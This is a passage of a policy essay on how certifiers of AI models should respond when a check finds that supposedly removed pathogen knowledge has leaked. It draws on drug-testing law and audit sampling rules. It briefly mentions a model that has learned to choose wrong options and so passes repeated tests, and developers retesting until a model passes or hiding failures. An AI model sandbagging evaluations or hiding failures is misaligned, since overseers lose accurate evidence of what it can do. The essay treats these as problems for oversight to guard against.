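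A drug company can't turn a failed result into a pass by averaging it with other results. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% average 90%, which would pass, but the individual results show that something is wrong with the tablets or the test. Averages are especially misleading when the test is meant to measure variation between tablets. A tester of the pathogen model could make the same mistake by averaging across viruses. If the model scores 25% on nine viruses, no better than guessing, and 95% on a tenth, its average is only 32%. The tester may average repeated answers to the same question if the written method calls for it from the start.

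A drug company must continue its investigation after it rejects a batch. The binding rule, eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, requires the company to investigate any failure thoroughly, even if it has already distributed the batch, and to extend the investigation to other batches and products that the same problem may have affected. If an approved drug is already on sale, the company must also alert the FDA within three working days, unless it shows by then that the result was invalid.

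### The Barr Laboratories ruling

The US government and the drug maker Barr Laboratories fought over these questions in court in 1992. The government accused Barr of explaining away failed tests. It argued that a batch fails after a single failed test unless the company can show that the result was invalid. Barr replied that a batch fails only when further tests confirm the first result.

Judge Alfred Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey rejected both sides' positions in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (February 1993). He called the government's rule extreme because it would condemn a batch over one bad tablet in a million tested. He also rejected Barr's routine for failures it couldn't explain. Under that routine, two more analysts retested the sample. If both got passing results, Barr averaged all three results and released the batch if the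 average passed.

Wolin declined to set a fixed number of retests, because the right number depends on the test and the product's history. An FDA inspector had testified that three passes out of four, or five out of six, could not override a failure, but that seven out of eight might. Wolin required companies to start investigating a failure before they retest and to finish the investigation within 30 business days.

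In one case, Barr tested ten tablets from a batch of aspirin with codeine, and one had only 64.8% of the codeine it should have had. Fifty more tablets passed, and Barr released the batch. Wolin ordered a recall because the product had a history of uneven tablets and Barr had no reason to think the first ten were unrepresentative. The fifty passes did not explain the failure, and patients might receive other bad tablets. Similarly, fifty harmless answers from the pathogen model don't make up for one that reveals a dangerous procedure.

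Wolin recalled 12 of the 15 batches in dispute. He spared one that had failed two kinds of test, because Barr had investigated both failures thoroughly and considered all the data. He also ordered Barr to validate 39 products again. In the meantime, Barr had to stop distributing 24 of them but could keep selling the other 15 under stricter testing.

The FDA later put parts of the ruling into its guide for inspecting laboratories, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet's *QUALITY CONTROL LAB DATA MUST BE RETAINED BY PHARMACEUTICAL FIRMS*. Barr's obligations continued under a consent order. Pink Sheet's *BARR LABS OUT-OF-SPEC TEST RESULTS FOR ALL REINTRODUCED PRODUCTS MUST BE REPORTED* describes a duty to tell the FDA about every failed test of a product that returned to sale, for two years after the agency approved its validation, unless the failure was a clearly documented laboratory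 error. A certifier could put a developer on similar probation after a serious failure.

### Retesting until the model passes

The FDA calls it "testing into compliance" when a company repeats a test until it passes and ignores the earlier failures. AI developers could easily do the same. A model's answers usually vary between runs because the software picks words partly at random, and the tester may draw new questions each time.

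Suppose a bad model passes a test 40% of the time. If each attempt is independent, the chance that it passes at least once in three tries is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

A model that retains the knowledge has a 92% chance of passing at least once in five tries, and over 99% in ten. A single test has a sensitivity of 60%, but allowing three tries reduces the sensitivity of the whole procedure to 22%. If the starting risk that a model retains the knowledge is 10% and clean models pass 95% of the time, a pass on a single test lowers that risk to 4.5%. A pass that the developer got by trying up to three times lowers it only to 8%, and a reader who sees just the final pass can't tell which procedure produced it.

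Retesting is valid if the certifier counts every result. With the 70% test from the start of this section, a first failure puts the risk at 61%. A second failure, on an independent check, raises it to 96%. If the model passes the later checks instead, the risk falls gradually:

| Results so far | Risk that the model is bad |
|---|---|
| One failure | 61% |
| One failure, one pass | 33% |
| One failure, two passes | 13% |
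| One failure, three passes | 4.7% |
| One failure, four passes | 1.5% |

After a failure, a model needs four passes to reach 3.4%, compared with one if it had never failed. The passes must also come from checks with unrelated weaknesses, because a model that has learned to choose wrong options will pass the same multiple-choice test any number of times.

### How auditors treat an error in a sample

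When financial auditors find an error in a sample, there are probably also similar errors in the accounts they didn't examine. The sampling standard ISA 530, in the British regulator's edition (FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530* (2009)), requires auditors to investigate the cause of each error and to project the errors they find onto the whole population. If an auditor checks $100,000 of the furniture wholesaler's $1 million in customer debts and finds them overstated by $4,000, a simple projection for the full $1 million is $40,000, which is uncomfortably close to the $50,000 limit in the PCAOB's example.

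The wholesaler's managers might say that the error was a one-off. Auditors may leave an error out of the projection only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the rest. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022) still defines such an anomaly this way. By this standard, a developer who calls a leaked answer a fluke would have to supply more evidence than further passes on the same test.

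Two other rules in the FRC's edition would be useful for AI models. When errors share a feature, such as a location or a period of time, auditors may examine every item with that feature. If all the leaked answers come from papers in one language, a certifier could test every model trained on that language. An auditor must also count a selected item as an error if she can't examine it, for example because the company lost the document, and has no suitable alternative. A developer that deleted the checkpoint the certifier asked for would therefore fail that check, so deleting a bad checkpoint would be no safer than handing it over.

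Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450* (2025), an error in the accounts that arose from a breakdown in the company's controls is evidence that there may be others, so the auditor must consider changing her plan. If managers correct the accounts at her request, she must test again to see whether errors remain.

Auditors also raise their assessment of risk when a control fails unexpectedly often, unless other evidence supports the original assessment. A certifier can estimate how much one failure should change her own assessment. In the earlier example, 11 clean models supported a control risk below 0.25 with 95% confidence. If the twelfth model fails, the same calculation only supports a control risk below about 0.34. She can then allow her checks to miss only about 7% of bad models, down from 10%, and the pipeline needs six more clean models in a row to get back below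 0.25.

This calculation assumes the failure was bad luck in an unchanged pipeline. If the auditor traces it to a gap in the filter, the same gap affected the 11 earlier models, which may have passed only because the spot-checks didn't test for what the filter missed. She should then stop relying on the pipeline and set control risk at 1 until the developer fixes the gap and revalidates the pipeline.

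### A sequence for AI models

No regulator appears to have adopted a procedure for failed checks of knowledge removal. The following proposal adapts the drug and auditing rules:

1. Hold or restrict the model. The developer postpones any planned release. If the model is already in use on the developer's servers, it blocks questions on the subject or limits access to customers it has vetted. It preserves the weights, transcripts and training records, and tells the regulator within three working days.
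2. Confirm the result. The first tester looks for mistakes in her own saved material. A second tester then runs a different kind of check, such as a relearning test if the model failed on written questions. They fix the number of checks beforehand and report them all.
3. Trace the cause. An auditor searches the training data for the leaked information, reruns the filter on anything she finds, and compares the logs with the documented pipeline.
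4. Examine related models. These include models trained on the same data or with the same filter, and compressed or customised versions of the failed model. If the developer bought the faulty data from a supplier, they also include other developers' models trained on it.
5. Repair the model, retrain it or withdraw it.
6. Decide what happens to the certificate.

Steps 2 to 4 could have the same 30-business-day limit as in the Barr ruling. The certifier should take the first step without waiting for the others, because a restriction is easy to lift if the failure turns out to be a false alarm.

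The cause determines how far the consequences spread:

| Finding | The model | The certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Documented fault in the test, and a sound test passes | Restrictions end | Stands, with the failed result on record |
| No cause found | Restrictions stay until enough independent checks pass | Suspended, then restored or withdrawn |
| Fault in one run | Retrained, or withdrawn | Withdrawn for this model and its derived versions |
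| Fault in the pipeline | Retrained with a corrected filter, or withdrawn | Withdrawn for every model that shares the fault |
| Inference from permitted data | Restricted, or retrained with a wider filter | Withdrawn for this model, and suspended for others at least as capable |

A developer does not always have to retrain from the beginning. If unfiltered papers entered only in the final phase of training, the developer can go back to a checkpoint from before that phase and repeat it with clean data. The new model will never have been trained on the papers. If the papers were in the main phase, the developer has to repeat most or all of the training. Keeping the checkpoints, and records of which data was used when, could save a developer a great deal of money.

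If a model fails a check because it inferred the removed knowledge, a wider filter may not fix the problem, because nobody knows in advance how much general biology the developer must drop before the model can no longer work out the missing step. The developer could try several filters on smaller models, but those might be unable to make the inference with any filter. Restricting the model may be the only practical choice.

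### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that runs the pathogen model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user within minutes. If the developer keeps records of users' questions, it can also search them to see whether anyone has already obtained the leaked information. A drug recall is harder because the company has to find each box and may learn too late that patients have taken the tablets.

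If the developer has published the weights, it can take down its own copy and ask other websites and cloud companies to do the same. It can also offer a corrected version, which honest customers will probably adopt. But anyone who kept the old files can go on using them, and people who want the dangerous knowledge have the strongest reason to keep them. The first step of the sequence therefore does little to reduce the danger.

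Customers who built products on a certified model need to know if its certificate no longer holds, but announcing the failure may increase the risk of misuse by telling people who want the removed information which version to look for. The certifier could publish the withdrawal and the version number, and give the details of the leak only to the regulator and to companies that can act on them. The announcement would still help attackers somewhat, but less than publishing the prompt that extracted the information would.

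It would be better to find failures before a model's weights are released, so a regulator could require developers to host the model for several months first, while the certifier tests it and outside researchers try to break it. Ordinary use would not reveal knowledge that returns only after retraining, so the certifier would have to run relearning tests during that period. Developers of open models would object to the delay, and a few months of testing can't cover every method that attackers will invent later. But a recall would work for any failure found in those months, because the weights would not yet be public.

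### Repair by unlearning

Retraining a large model is so expensive that a developer will want to remove the leaked knowledge from the finished model by unlearning instead. The certifier must then decide whether successful unlearning can restore a certificate that was based on filtering.

Drug law offers some support for allowing repairs. American rules let a company reprocess a rejected batch if the result meets all the standards. In the Barr case, Judge Wolin accepted occasional remixing of unevenly blended powders. But he treated frequent remixing as a sign that the process didn't work, and as a reason to doubt the batches that had passed without it. By the same reasoning, a developer that has to repair one model after another by unlearning doesn't have a working filter.

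Unlike a properly remixed powder, which is as good as one that mixed well the first time, an unlearned model is usually not as good as one that never had the knowledge. Further training or compression can bring the knowledge back, so a repaired model might pass the question it had failed and still be less safe than one trained on filtered data.

The repair may also be too narrow. If the certifier's test found one leaked step, the developer will naturally aim the unlearning at that step, although the model probably learned other things from the same paper. The certifier therefore needs new questions on the whole subject, since the developer has in effect trained the model on the old ones.

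For these reasons, unlearning shouldn't restore the original certificate, which stated that the model had never learned the material. That isn't true. The developer could apply for a different certificate, stating that it found and suppressed a leak, how much retraining the repaired model withstood, and that any compression or further training voids the certificate. Such a certificate might be adequate for a hosted model, because users can't alter its weights and the developer can watch for attempts to extract the knowledge, but it would be a poor basis for releasing the weights.

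A developer could overturn this rule with evidence that its repaired model resists varied relearning tests as well as a properly filtered reference model does. The certifier would then have little reason to treat one as more dangerous than the other, but she would still have to correct what the certificate says about the training data.

### Automatic suspension or discretion

Under an automatic rule, such as the lapsing of findings that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes, the developer can't bargain over the outcome, and the certifier doesn't have to choose between safety and a client's goodwill. A certifier with discretion can easily delay acting, as the French agency did when it accepted PIP's answers in 2001.

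But a rule that withdrew a certificate after any failed check would often punish honest developers. Suppose a developer releases eight clean models a year and the certifier runs two checks on each, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance of at least one false failure during the year is

1 − 0.95^16 ≈ 56%

If the certifier acts only when a second, independent check also fails, the chance drops to about 4%. But each pair of checks then catches only 49% of bad models, compared with 70% for a single check. Requiring confirmation before taking any action would therefore leave many bad models on sale.

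The two approaches can be combined by suspending the certificate automatically after a single failure and leaving the final decision to the certifier's judgement. She could restore the certificate if she documented a fault in the test, or if enough independent checks passed to bring the estimated risk back to the level she originally certified (four passes in the example above). If neither happened within 30 business days, the certificate would end. This deadline would give the developer a reason to help find the cause, because it would no longer benefit from delay.

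Developers currently make most decisions of this kind at their own discretion. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests. It had not announced a failed test, so the case shows that a developer may delay a major model as a precaution, without an automatic rule requiring it. The case is weaker evidence of what a developer would do with a model that was already earning money.

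The stricter the penalty for a failure, the more a developer gains by not looking for one. It might stop testing subjects where it expects trouble, or tell its engineers not to write down what they find. Suppose a developer has found a failure. Reporting it costs R, and hiding it costs L if the certifier finds out, which she does with probability d. Reporting is cheaper if

R ≤ dL

If a developer would lose $40 million when a hidden failure is discovered, and the certifier would discover half of hidden failures, then hiding one costs the developer $20 million on average. Reporting a failure must cost no more than that, or the developer will have a financial reason to hide it. The certifier should therefore be more lenient about failures that developers report than about those she discovers herself. For example, she could let a developer that reports a failure keep its hosted model available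 to vetted customers during the investigation.

Leniency for self-reported failures doesn't help with a developer that never tests, since it has nothing to report. If the certifier also accepts ignorance as an excuse, the developer's best option is not to test. The certifier should therefore require a minimum set of internal tests, and punish failures that those tests would have revealed as heavily as failures the developer hid.

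The certifier may not want to find failures either. If a model she certified fails a check, blaming the test is more comfortable than admitting that her earlier work missed something. Someone who had no part in the original certificate should decide whether to accept that explanation, and should understand the tests well enough to challenge it. Wolin had little confidence in Barr's failure investigations, which an employee with no scientific training had final authority to approve.
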